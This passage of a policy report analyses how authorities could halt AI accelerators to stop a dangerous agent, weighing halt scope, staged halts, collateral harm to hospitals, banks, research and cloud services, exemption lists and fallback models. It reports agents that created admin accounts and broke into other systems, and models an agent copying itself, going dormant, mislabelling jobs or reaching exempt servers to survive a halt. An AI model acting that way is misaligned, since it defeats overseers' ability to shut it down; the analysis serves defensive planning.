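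OpenAI's shutdown started narrowly. Soon after the alert, it stopped the cybersecurity test that the agents were taking, and on July 20 it blocked that test from running at all. It also removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and cut outside network access for the research system they had used. OpenAI then widened the shutdown to the model's whole family. On July 29, it found a checkpoint that the earlier sweep had missed, possibly because the checkpoint had seen little use. If a company can overlook a checkpoint of its own model, an outside authority should expect to overlook some copies too.

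### Choosing the scope with incomplete knowledge

When tracing leaves several possible locations, how much to halt depends on how likely each location is, how much collateral damage halting it would do, and how much harm the halt would avert. In an invented example, one dangerous copy is running in one of 20 clusters, and halting any cluster does one unit of collateral damage. Three clusters hold the copy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 17 share the remaining 0.1 equally. Let *H* be the harm, in the same units, that a halt averts if it catches the copy, and assume the alarm is real.

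Halting a cluster is worthwhile if its probability multiplied by *H* is more than one unit. The likeliest cluster is worth halting when *H* exceeds 1.7, the second when it exceeds 5 and the third when it exceeds 10. Each of the other 17 has a probability of about 0.6%, so it is worth halting only when *H* exceeds 170. Halting the three likeliest clusters therefore gives 90% coverage for 3 units and is the best choice for any harm between 10 and 170 units. Halting the rest adds ten percentage points of coverage for another 17 units.

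The example also lets us calculate the value of better tracing. If *H* is 100, halting three clusters averts an expected 90 units of harm and loses 3 units, a net gain of 87. Investigators who knew the right cluster could halt it alone, averting all 100 units and losing 1, a net gain of 99. Knowing the right cluster would be worth 12 units, four times the loss from the three-cluster halt.

Now suppose there are two copies, each placed independently with the same probabilities, and the halt averts harm only if it catches both. The coverage is then the square of the coverage for one copy.

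| Clusters halted, likeliest first | Cost | Coverage with one copy | Coverage with two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 36% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 90% | 81% |
| 10 | 10 | 94% | 89% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Halting the last 17 clusters now adds 19 points of coverage for the same 17 units, so it is worthwhile once *H* exceeds about 89. Each of those clusters also averts slightly more expected harm than the one before, because catching one copy is more useful when the halt is more likely to catch the other. At *H* = 90, halting a fourth cluster averts only 0.96 units of expected harm for a loss of 1, but halting all 17 averts 17.1 for a loss of 17. An official who widened the halt one cluster at a time, checking whether each addition was worthwhile on its own, would wrongly stop at three.

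The best choice therefore jumps from three clusters to all 20. With one copy, the best choice also changes at a single value of *H*, but only because the other 17 clusters are exactly alike. If their probabilities differed, the number of clusters worth halting would grow gradually as *H* rose. With two copies, small differences would not remove the jump.

With 20 independent copies, halting the three most likely clusters would catch them all only 12% of the time, and a narrow halt would never be the best choice. It would be better to halt nothing if the harm was below 20 units and everything if it was above. Assuming independence may also be too optimistic, because an agent could deliberately put its second copy where investigators were unlikely to look. If that copy was certain to be in one of the 17 unlikely clusters, halting the other three would never catch both copies.

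However, a total halt is harder to justify if the copies might be running elsewhere. If each of the two copies has a 10% chance of being outside the 20 clusters, halting all 20 stops both copies only 81% of the time, and the harm needed to justify the halt rises from 89 to about 110 units.

Partial halts remain useful when harm grows with each surviving copy. If two copies are stealing money from separate victims, catching one prevents half the loss. Halting three clusters averts 90% of the expected harm, whether or not the copies' locations are independent. Halting all 20 is again worthwhile only if the total harm exceeds 170 units. A system that can rebuild itself from one surviving copy is closer to the all-or-nothing case.

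### Halting in steps

Operators don't have to decide at the start how much to halt. In the one-copy example, they could halt the three clusters most likely to be running the agent, check whether it was still active, and halt the other 17 only if it was. The first step has a 90% chance of being enough, so they would halt 4.7 clusters on average instead of 20. If the agent cannot move in the meantime, this plan is certain to catch it.

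If the check shows that the agent is still active after the first halt, it must be in one of the other 17 clusters, and the probability for each rises from 0.6% to 5.9%. Halting all 17 is then worthwhile if the harm exceeds 17 units, whereas before the check the harm had to exceed 170.

But checking takes time, which the agent could use to copy itself somewhere outside the 20 clusters. Let *m* be the probability that it does so before the second step. The plan fails if the agent was not in the first three clusters and escapes, which has probability 0.1 × *m*. The plan saves an expected 15.3 units compared with halting everything at once, so it is the better choice if 0.1 × *m* × *H* is less than 15.3.

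| Chance that the agent escapes during the check | Halting in two steps is better if the harm is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530 units |
| 50% | 306 units |
| 100% | 153 units |

Halting the three most likely clusters one at a time, with a check after each, could reduce the expected loss from halting to 3.3 units, a saving of at most 1.4 units. But if the agent had a 10% chance of escaping during each check, the risk of failure would rise from 1% to 6.6%. The added risk would outweigh the saving if a failure caused more than 25 units of harm.

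As with a staged halt of many sites, operators can gain time by first disconnecting the clusters they have not yet halted. But an agent that noticed the first halt could go dormant, so an end to the attacks would not prove that the halt had worked. To confirm that, investigators would have to find the copy on a halted machine. Suspending virtual machines instead of cutting the power would preserve their memory for inspection.

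Starting with a broad halt and then narrowing it gives the agent less time to move than starting with a narrow one. If one unit is the cost of halting a cluster for a day, halting all 20 for an hour costs about 0.8 units. Restarting them adds 5 units if each restart costs a quarter of a unit, bringing the total to 5.8, not much above the 4.7 for halting three clusters first. This works only if investigators can find the agent within the hour. After OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it took nine days to find the last checkpoint, even though it was searching its own systems.

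## What hospitals, finance, research and cloud services would lose

The calculations for choosing a halt's scope assigned every cluster one unit of collateral damage, but the harm from stopping real clusters varies widely. Shoppers can notice within seconds when a cluster that screens card payments stops, while one that ranks candidate drugs could sit idle all weekend with little harm.

No one has halted a large share of the world's accelerators, so most of the evidence about losses comes from accidental outages. Many of these hit ordinary servers without accelerators, which store patient records and bank balances and run websites and login systems. A halt of accelerators alone would leave those servers running, so figures from these outages are a poor guide to what it would disrupt. They are more useful for estimating the losses from cutting power to a whole building.

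The table lists services that do need accelerators. Its entries are typical, and individual organizations differ.

| Service | Where the accelerators usually are | When people notice the loss | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging urgent scans | Hospital server room or vendor's cloud | Within minutes, for a few patients | Radiologists sort the scans themselves |
| Writing up consultations | Cloud | At the next appointment | Doctors type their notes |
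| Turning scanner signals into images | Inside the scanner | During the scan | Another scanner, if there is one |
| Newer fraud checks on payments | Bank's own or rented data center | Within a second | Simpler rules on ordinary processors |
| AI weather forecasts | Weather service's computers or cloud | At the next forecast, usually within hours | Conventional forecasts |
| Drug simulations | Laboratory cluster or cloud | Within days | Usually nothing; the work waits |
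| Coding assistants and customer chat | Cloud | Within seconds | Another model, or people |

### Hospitals

Much of the AI in hospitals examines images. One common type of program checks each new CT scan for signs of a stroke or bleeding and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list. Without it, radiologists would read scans in the order they arrived or by the urgency doctors had assigned. Most patients would be no worse off, but a patient with an unsuspected stroke might wait an extra hour for treatment, losing brain tissue every minute. These programs are small compared with language models, so a hospital might be able to run some of them on ordinary processors, though more slowly.

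Note-taking software drafts the doctor's record of a consultation from the audio. Doctors would notice its loss by the next appointment, but it would rarely be dangerous. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day and spent five extra minutes typing for each would lose 100 minutes, and the clinic would have to see fewer people or stay open later.

Some CT and MRI scanners contain NVIDIA GPUs that help turn raw measurements into a picture, so without those chips there may be no image to read. A cloud halt would not affect them, because they are in the hospital. In the invented case, cutting power to the data center would take away the software that helps the radiologists, but they could still scan patients. The scanners' chips would be at risk only if a licensing scheme covered them and their licenses lapsed.

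The most detailed measurements of hospitals losing their computers are from July 19, 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines. Staff had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, studied US hospitals that use Epic, a common patient-record system. They had already built a monitoring system to detect ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment.

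The system probed the hospitals' public internet addresses every three hours. Every two and a half hours, it checked the interfaces through which the hospitals share patient records. The researchers counted a disruption when the number of addresses that answered differed from the hospital's recent average by at least two standard deviations, or when an interface stopped answering. They compared the day of the outage with the two weeks on either side.

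Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) had disruptions right after the update. Researchers then investigated 1,098 services that had gone down and sorted them by importance to patients.

| Type of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 239 | Viewing scans and records, fetal monitoring |
| Hospital operations | 169 | Staff schedules, networked printers |
| Research | 58 | Clinical trial databases |
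| Irrelevant or unidentified | 631 | Donation pages, software still in testing |

Recovery took less than six hours in 58% of cases and more than 48 hours in 8%. These are probably shares of hospitals, although the paper and its correction, *Errors in Results* (2025), call them shares of services. The counts behind them, 321 and 43, imply a total of about 553, and the address scans flagged 553 hospitals. The record-sharing interfaces of 52 organizations, representing 299 hospitals, also stopped responding. Half of those organizations recovered within 5.1 hours.

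Halting only accelerators would cause very little of this disruption, since records, schedules and scan viewers run on ordinary computers. Cutting power to a data center that held a hospital's records could cause much of it. The study's evidence is weakest for that case because its scans had trouble detecting cloud-hosted services. It also measured which computers stopped responding, not what happened to patients, and some hospitals may have found ways to keep working.

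Longer outages have also affected hospitals whose own systems were working. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments near a San Diego health care organization that was under attack for a month. Visits to the two departments rose 15%, from 6,114 in the period before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Ambulance arrivals and waiting times also increased, and more patients left without seeing a doctor.

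*Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure, reports that when a cyberattack forces a hospital onto manual procedures, the disruption lasts 24 days or more on average and costs about $10 million, or roughly $400,000 a day. These hospitals lost ordinary computers too, so the figure is far too high for a hospital that loses only image triage and dictation. It is a more reasonable guide to what a hospital might lose if a long building-wide halt took its records offline.

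### Finance

Banks have screened card payments with software for decades, and much of it still runs on ordinary processors. Accelerators are more useful for newer models that look for patterns across a customer's whole history. A bank has to approve or refuse each payment almost at once, so it couldn't hold payments until the accelerators came back. It would have to use simpler rules, which let more fraud through or refuse more honest customers.

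Suppose a bank handles $500 million of card payments a day, and criminals attempt another $1 million in fraudulent payments. If the bank's AI model catches 80% of the fraud and its simpler rules catch 50%, losing the model would cost $300,000 a day. The bank could tighten the rules, but if that meant refusing another 1% of honest payments, it would block $5 million of purchases a day to save at most $300,000. Most of those shoppers would probably pay another way, so the loss would be smaller than $5 million. But fraud could grow once criminals noticed the weaker checks.

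Live trading does not depend heavily on cloud AI. The fastest firms make decisions in millionths of a second on their own machines beside the exchange, and no cloud language model can answer that quickly. Investors use language models mostly to read and summarize information before they trade.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses ChatGPT outages to measure how much investors relied on it. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, and for companies whose shareholders included more institutions that trade often. Both patterns are consistent with professional investors using ChatGPT to digest news, and they make it less likely that the outages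 just coincided with quiet trading days.

The loss would be smaller than the fall in trading volume, because investors can make many of the trades later. The harm would come from prices taking longer to reflect company announcements. Cheng and colleagues found that prices also moved less during the outages, which is consistent with less trading by well-informed investors.

Individual investors reduced their trading by a similar amount. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, compared five-minute intervals and found that their trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages. The result held after excluding days with company news and outages shorter than half an hour. Both studies use data from ChatGPT's early years, so their figures can't serve as estimates for 2026. Far more people use these tools now, which would make the effect larger, but they also have more competing tools to switch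 to.

In a rare case of a government-ordered stop, Italy's data protection authority took ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that analysts based in Italy then issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. They also report that the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares widened, which makes trading more expensive, and that it widened particularly for companies that few analysts followed. The comparison with foreign analysts works only because the ban was limited to Italy, whereas a worldwide halt would put every analyst in the same position.

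A study of cryptocurrency traders distinguishes writing trading software from using it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of 5,868 AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see when a trader releases a new program and when that program trades. The table shows how many traders released new trading programs around an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, relative to normal.

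| Day | Traders releasing a new program | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 67% | 49–92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57–117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51–86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90–169% |

Programs already in use kept trading during outages. Arbitrage, which profits from price differences between markets, ran at 99% of its normal rate. The same traders released other kinds of programs about as often as usual, so a general slowdown is unlikely to explain the drop.

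One kind of trade, liquidations, did fall. In a liquidation, a program repays part of a borrower's debt in exchange for discounted collateral. In most comparisons, liquidations ran at between a quarter and a half of their usual rate. It is unclear whether the outages caused this. Wu does not attribute the drop to them, because some of it came before the outages and liquidations come in bursts when prices move.

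A financial firm's ability to switch suppliers may matter more than how much it uses any one of them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned about reliance on a few AI suppliers that would be hard to replace. Investment Executive's *As AI takes off, regulators struggle to keep up* explains that this reliance extends to specialized hardware, cloud computing and ready-made models. In an August 2026 letter (FSB, 2026), FSB chair Andrew Bailey urged financial firms to make sure their critical suppliers could withstand disruption.

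Cheng told Lee that fears of a market shutdown from the failure of one AI tool were "unwarranted because competing tools are available". Competing tools would help during an outage at one company, but they may not help if the chips are halted, since a bank that moves from ChatGPT to Claude may still depend on accelerators in the same region or under the same licensing scheme. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at once, according to OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). Service returned gradually. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of news reports and doesn't measure the harm the outages caused.

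### Research

A halt would delay most research computing and destroy some, depending on whether the results would still be useful later and whether the researchers had saved their progress.

Weather forecasts lose their value quickly, and a missed one is useless once the weather has happened. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model since February 2025, alongside a conventional one that calculates the physics of the atmosphere on ordinary processors. Losing the AI model would make its forecasts somewhat less accurate, but the conventional forecast would still arrive. AI forecasts also need very little hardware. Google DeepMind's GraphCast model can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. Switzerland's weather service is more exposed because it runs even its physics-based model on GPUs.

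A short halt would usually do little harm to drug discovery. Researchers use accelerators to predict the shapes of proteins, rank millions of candidate molecules and simulate how the best ones attach to their targets. A drug typically takes ten years or more to reach patients, so a week's halt adds about 0.2% to that time. A halt could do more damage where computing directs a live experiment. If a model chooses the next test for a robot laboratory each night, cells may die or reagents may expire while the laboratory waits. DNA sequencing is less vulnerable. GPUs in or beside some sequencers translate raw electrical signals into genetic letters, and a laboratory that stores the signals can translate them later.

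Long simulations depend on checkpoints, as AI training runs do. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. In 1974, the computer scientist John Young derived a simple approximation for the best interval:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Suppose a simulation on 64 accelerators takes 5 minutes to save its progress and fails about once a day, or every 1,440 minutes. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 1,440), or 120 minutes. A halt without warning then destroys one hour of work on average, or 64 accelerator-hours. If the halt lasts three days, it also prevents 4,608 accelerator-hours of new computing, 72 times the amount destroyed. Five minutes' warning would let the simulation save its progress and avoid losing completed work.

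If the same simulation had no checkpoints and needed 30 days, a halt on day 29 would force the researchers to start again. Small research groups are more likely than large AI companies to lose work this way, because they often write their own software and may not have added a way to save and resume.

Even with a good checkpoint, researchers may not be able to resume work as soon as the chips are back on. On a shared supercomputer, a project that misses its reserved time may have to wait weeks for another turn. If the dangerous agent had access to the laboratory's storage, investigators might keep the files as evidence, or the laboratory might want to check them before using them.

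### Software, customer service and government

Programmers who use AI would notice a halt within seconds. Their finished software would mostly keep running, as the trading programs did, unless it called a model each time someone used it. An online shop could still take orders without its programmers' coding assistant, but its search box would stop working if it ran on a language model.

Many customers of AI services have already experienced short outages. Wu's registry includes 709 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, with an average of 3.6 hours, across 17 companies that make AI models. At least one of the 17 companies was having such a disruption about one-seventh of the time. This shows that customers can cope with brief failures of one supplier, but it is little evidence of how they would cope with losing several for a week.

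Few of these disruptions seem to have been failures of accelerators. Among those with a stated cause, 27% began with a cloud supplier, 20% with a change to software or settings, and 19% with more demand than the service could handle. Only the last category clearly resembles a shortage of chips, and 95% of the companies' status reports gave no cause at all. Several well-documented cases likewise involved ordinary servers:

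- On November 18, 2025, a networking supplier's faulty settings made ChatGPT's website fail for about three hours. The mobile apps and the service for developers kept working, OpenAI (2025) reported.
- On April 28, 2026, Claude was unavailable or unreliable for 78 minutes because of login and other errors, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). The failure also affected its coding tool and its service for governments.
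- In July 2026, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex partly failed after the loss of one regional copy of an identity database, as the software company ilert explains in its account of the outage at OpenAI. A separate report, The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026), counted four incidents at the company in four days that month.

In each case, customers lost the service even though the chips probably still worked. If an authority left a hospital's accelerators running but cut off its login server, the hospital would be no better off than if both had been stopped.

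The largest cloud outage of recent years also began with ordinary software. Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, an automated system at Amazon Web Services (AWS) deleted the internet address of a widely used database service in northern Virginia. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that engineers restored the database in just under three hours. But the system that starts new virtual machines had lost contact with many of its servers during the failure and became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to them. Customers could not start new machines normally until about 14 hours after the outage began, though machines already running stayed healthy.

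The outage took banks, games, messaging apps and government websites offline in several countries. CyberCube, a company that models digital risks for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. The top of that range is 15 times the bottom, so the cost of even a past outage is hard to estimate. Halting only the accelerators in the same region would have spared most of those services. A regional power cut would have been considerably worse than the outage, because it would also have stopped the machines that kept running.

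In a small study of a longer loss of access, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to do without language models for four working days. The ten participants whose results they kept wrote 200 diary entries. Some postponed tasks until the study was over, dropped them, or accepted lower standards. An English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took so long. Others found that asking a colleague worked better than asking a chatbot.

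Six of the ten participants were students, and all of them knew they could use the models again within days. One said she would not have taken part with a coding assignment due. People could not choose a convenient week for a real halt. But the participants were competing with classmates and colleagues who still had AI, and a general halt would remove that pressure.

Customer service would suffer most where AI has replaced staff instead of helping them. Wu cites *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which found that support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept much of their extra speed when it went down, because they had learned from it. Workers don't build up that skill when a model answers customers directly. If a company receives 10,000 questions a day and its AI resolves 7,000, losing the AI would more than triple the work of the staff who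 handle the other 3,000.

Governments use the same commercial models for drafting, translation and programming, so an agency's assistant can fail when everyone else's does, as it did in April. Tax and benefit payments mostly run on ordinary computers and would continue. NVIDIA lists city traffic management among the uses of its GPUs. As with medical scanners, the location of the chips determines whether a halt would reach such a system.

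The June 2026 order against two Claude models shows how little notice customers might get. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on a Friday, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. Customers could switch to the company's other models, so for many the loss was in quality. After lawmakers proposed giving the US government wider shutdown powers, TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a sudden stop could interrupt work at any business without another model ready.

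### A rough daily cost

A first estimate of the cost of a day without AI services is the sellers' daily revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), or $137 million a day. Customers pay the two companies a total of about $322 million a day, or $13 million an hour.

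This is a rough minimum for the value of a day's service, because customers would not keep paying for something worth less to them than its price. Many probably value it at several times the price, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. The sum also leaves out Google, the Chinese AI companies, and every hospital, bank or laboratory that runs its own models. It does not include harm to third parties, such as a stroke patient whose scan waits in a queue.

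Revenue is a less reliable lower bound on the loss from a short halt. A programmer who does Tuesday's work on Wednesday loses time but not the whole value of the work, and a subscriber pays the same monthly fee even if the service fails for an hour. The two revenue figures also aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full, as Axios noted in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

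The same method gives a price for narrower halts. If accelerators rent for an assumed $3 an hour, stopping all 8,000 in the invented building costs $576,000 a day in rent, while stopping only the 320 that the software firm uses costs about $23,000. The hospital's 480 accelerators account for about $35,000 of the total and the bank's 800 for about $58,000. Anyone who ranked customers by rent would therefore protect the bank before the hospital, although delays at the hospital could lead to deaths.

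### How losses grow with time

For most services, multiplying a daily cost by the number of days would give the wrong total. A failure of a few seconds may cause no loss, because a program that gets no answer from a model will usually try again. In a longer failure, unfinished work piles up, and clearing it takes time even after the chips are running again.

Suppose a laboratory receives 10 analysis jobs an hour and its accelerators can process 12.5. After a halt, the backlog shrinks by only 2.5 jobs an hour because new jobs keep arriving. In the table, a job-hour is one job waiting for one hour.

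| Length of halt | Jobs waiting when it ends | Time to clear the backlog | Total waiting caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | 8 hours | 100 job-hours |
| 8 hours | 80 | 32 hours | 1,600 job-hours |
| 24 hours | 240 | 96 hours | 14,400 job-hours |

The last halt is 12 times as long as the first but causes 144 times as much waiting. In general, if jobs arrive at a rate *d*, accelerators are normally busy for a fraction *u* of the time, and the halt lasts *T* hours, the total waiting is *dT*²/(2(1 − *u*)). It grows with the square of the halt's length and is larger when the service has little spare capacity, as is common with accelerators.

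Wu's traders show a similar effect on a small scale. An eight-hour disruption reduced the number of traders releasing new programs by about 15% over four days. That amounts to 0.6 of a normal day's releases, although the disruption lasted only a third of a day. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost no loss to about 1.2 days, and the rebound on the third day could be chance. But the traders showed little sign of quickly making up all the lost time.

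Some services don't build up a queue. A bank that approves payments under weaker rules doesn't screen them later, so its losses grow roughly in proportion to the length of the halt until criminals adapt. Some losses occur all at once, when a court deadline passes or a batch of cells dies. Others may slow down as people find substitutes, rehire staff or relearn how to do the work themselves, although that takes weeks and some of the people who knew how will have left.

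The harm also depends on how many suppliers stop at once. When ransomware disrupted one health care organization in San Diego, nearby emergency departments could treat more patients, and when ChatGPT fails, a trader can try Claude. A halt that covers every provider in a country removes those alternatives, so it could easily do more harm than the same outages combined if they happened on separate days.

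## Keeping essential services running during a halt

Much of the harm from a broad halt would come from stopping a small share of the accelerators. In the invented data center, the hospital group and the bank rent 160 of the 1,000 servers, so a halt that spared those servers would still stop the other 84%. The operator could exempt the two customers' chips, stop less urgent jobs first, move the customers to a different model, or warn them before the halt. All of these measures need preparation, and some could also help the agent.

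### Exemption lists and separate pools

An exemption list names the users whose accelerators keep running when everyone else's stop. The simplest version gives those users their own pool of machines. In a data center, the pool would need separate racks, power feeds and network switches, so that a technician could cut off the rest of the building without interrupting the pool. Under a licensing scheme, the authorizer would use its chip registry to renew licenses only for the exempt users' chips.

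The list also has to include whatever those chips depend on. The hospital's scan-reading program needs the storage that holds the scans and the server that logs staff in. If the hospital buys dictation software from a vendor, the list would have to include the company that supplies its model. In *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, Josephson (2026) advises hospitals to map the work that depends on outside systems.

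The Texas blackouts of February 2021 show what can happen when a list leaves out a supplier. During a severe freeze, power plants failed across the state, and the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to black out customers to prevent the whole grid from collapsing. At the peak, utilities cut 20,000 megawatts of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages.

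The utilities had lists of critical customers, such as hospitals and police stations, and tried to keep their power on. But FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) found that most of the natural gas production and processing facilities it surveyed had no such protection. Utilities therefore cut power to some facilities that supplied fuel to power plants, which further reduced the electricity supply.

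The gaps in the lists did not start the crisis but made it worse, though no one knows by how much. Freezing weather caused more than half of the fall in gas production. Loss of power caused 23.5%, but that figure includes outages caused by the storm itself. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems, 60% had them before the first ordered blackout.

The lists of critical facilities had gaps for ordinary reasons. ERCOT decided how much demand to cut, but local utilities chose which circuits, so ERCOT did not foresee that its orders would cut power to gas facilities. The form for requesting critical status excluded "field services", and FERC and NERC think this may have deterred gas producers from applying. The revised form, ERCOT's *Application for Critical Load Serving Electric Generation and Cogeneration* (2021), still required a separate application to each utility. Some facilities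 may also have agreed in advance to lose power. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, as described by POWER magazine, found several dozen cases in which ERCOT cut off infrastructure in the state's largest oil and gas field under contracts that allowed interruptions.

A list of essential accelerators could fail in the same ways. A model company might not know that a hospital depends on it, or might assume that the hospital's vendor had applied for an exemption. The vendor might rent discounted "spot" machines, which cloud providers can take back at short notice. People might not discover these mistakes until the halt.

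Texas has since required officials to map its electricity supply chain and designate critical gas facilities. Only facilities that have prepared to operate in a weather emergency can be designated. The state's *Critical Natural Gas Guidance* ranks them in tiers and states that critical status does not guarantee uninterrupted power. A regulator could similarly require hospitals to secure their accelerators before exempting them from a halt.

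In Texas, utilities had to cut demand by a certain amount, so each circuit they protected left fewer others among which to rotate the blackouts. A halt of accelerators has no required reduction, but each exempt machine gives the agent another place where it might survive.

If one copy of the agent was equally likely to be on any of the building's servers, sparing the hospital and the bank would reduce coverage from 100% to 84%. But an agent that knew about the exemption would try to reach an exempt server. If it had an even chance of doing so before the halt, coverage would be 50%, even though only 16% of the servers were exempt. In the scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations within weeks, including utilities and hospital systems, the sort an exemption list would protect.

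Exempting specific programs would be safer than exempting whole customers. The hospital could run its scan-reading program on isolated chips that accept only approved software and have no general internet access. The operator could also disable the fast links between exempt chips. A model that takes up a terabyte does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so without those links it would run very slowly, if at all. These limits suit a small program that does the same thing every day, but they would rule out a general-purpose assistant, even if the hospital considered it essential.

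### Stopping the least urgent jobs first

Priority labels can protect essential work on shared machines. Customers label each job by how much delay it can tolerate, and the operator first slows or stops those that can tolerate the most. Emerald AI, which develops software for this purpose, tested the idea in May 2025 with Oracle, NVIDIA and a local utility in Phoenix, Arizona. They wanted to reduce strain on the power grid when demand was high, not to stop a dangerous AI system.

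Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*. It used 256 NVIDIA A100 accelerators in a commercial data center. The cluster ran mixtures of training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference jobs, and each job had one of four labels.

| Label | Largest loss of average speed over 3 to 6 hours | Jobs that had it in the trial |
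|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Most inference |
| Flex 1 | 10% | Some inference |
| Flex 2 | 25% | Fine-tuning and some inference |
| Flex 3 | 50% | Training, fine-tuning and some inference |

On each of two days, the software cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours, with a 15-minute transition at each end. It could lower the chips' power limits, pause jobs or run them on fewer accelerators. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within the limit set by its label.

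A later trial in London tested faster cuts. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96 newer accelerators reduced their power use by about 30% within 40 seconds of an order given without warning. In other tests, the cluster cut its power use by 10% to 40% for two to ten hours while high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed. The software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish.

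These results show that an operator can quickly slow some jobs while leaving others on the same cluster almost untouched. But both clusters were small, and the company that makes the software led both trials.

Slowing jobs within the limits of their labels also falls far short of a halt. If every server counts equally, the Phoenix cluster could have lost only 25% to 38% of its total work under the labels on its four mixtures of jobs. Cutting power reduces computing by even less, because many jobs lose little speed when the power limit first falls. Power limits are therefore useful to a utility but a weak way to restrain an agent.

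All the jobs in Phoenix were cooperative. The researchers chose the labels with industry partners and measured in advance how each job would respond to a power cut. Training jobs saved their progress when the software signaled them to. A dangerous agent could ignore that signal or claim the strictest label. Charging more for that label would discourage honest customers from exaggerating, but it would not deter an agent spending someone else's money.

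The software firm's agent might not need to lie about its work to keep running. The trial reserved Flex 0 for jobs such as real-time inference and did not interfere with them. An agent breaking into computers is also doing real-time inference, so an accurate label would make it one of the last jobs to stop.

Operators would therefore have to stop suspicious jobs first, whatever their labels, and use the labels to decide among the rest. The labels could also help them find machines for essential work. If the operator had to halt the hall that housed the hospital's 60 servers, it could pause training jobs elsewhere and move the hospital's programs onto the machines those jobs had been using.

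### Switching to another model

Under a proposal known as safe fallback, AI companies would prepare a weaker but more trustworthy substitute for each important use of a model. If they had to shut the model down, they would switch customers to the substitute until it was safe to return. The proposal compares this to the backup power that hospitals must have. For example, if a company found that its newest model was helping to attack other computers, it could send a hospital's dictation requests to an older model while it investigated. Doctors might have to correct more mistakes, but they could keep dictating their notes.

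A substitute model can take over only if accelerators are ready to run it. Suppose the main model uses 1,000 accelerators and an older substitute can handle the same requests with 500. Withdrawing the main model would free more than enough accelerators, but the company may have to check the servers before reusing them. If it kept 50 other accelerators loaded with the older model, they could take over 10% of the requests immediately. The company could give that capacity to hospitals and other essential users, then add more customers as it prepared more accelerators.

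The older model also has to work with customers' software. It may accept only shorter documents, lay out its answers differently or need differently worded instructions. A program built to read a patient's medication list in a certain format could fail, or it could put the wrong text in the record without anyone noticing. The company could look for such problems by regularly sending a small share of ordinary requests to the older model. Williams and colleagues moved 10% of a service's live requests from Virginia to Illinois, which shows that a company can redirect live requests without stopping the service. Both sites ran the same model, so this did not test compatibility.

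An older model may share the flaw that made the newer one dangerous. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped work involving the main model's whole family, so another model from that family would have been a poor substitute. A model from another company is less likely to have the same flaw but more likely to differ in ways that break customers' software. Going back several generations may be safer but could make the service too weak to be useful.

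All of this helps when an authority halts one model and leaves the chips running, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026. But substitute models also need accelerators, so if a halt stops all accelerators, the fallback has to run on ordinary processors or rely on people.

A small language model might still run on an ordinary server. To generate each token, the server has to read nearly all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes, so a server that reads 300 gigabytes a second can produce at most about 75 tokens a second for one user. That is fast enough to draft a consultation note, though probably a worse one than a larger model would write. A hospital would have to install and test the model before the halt.

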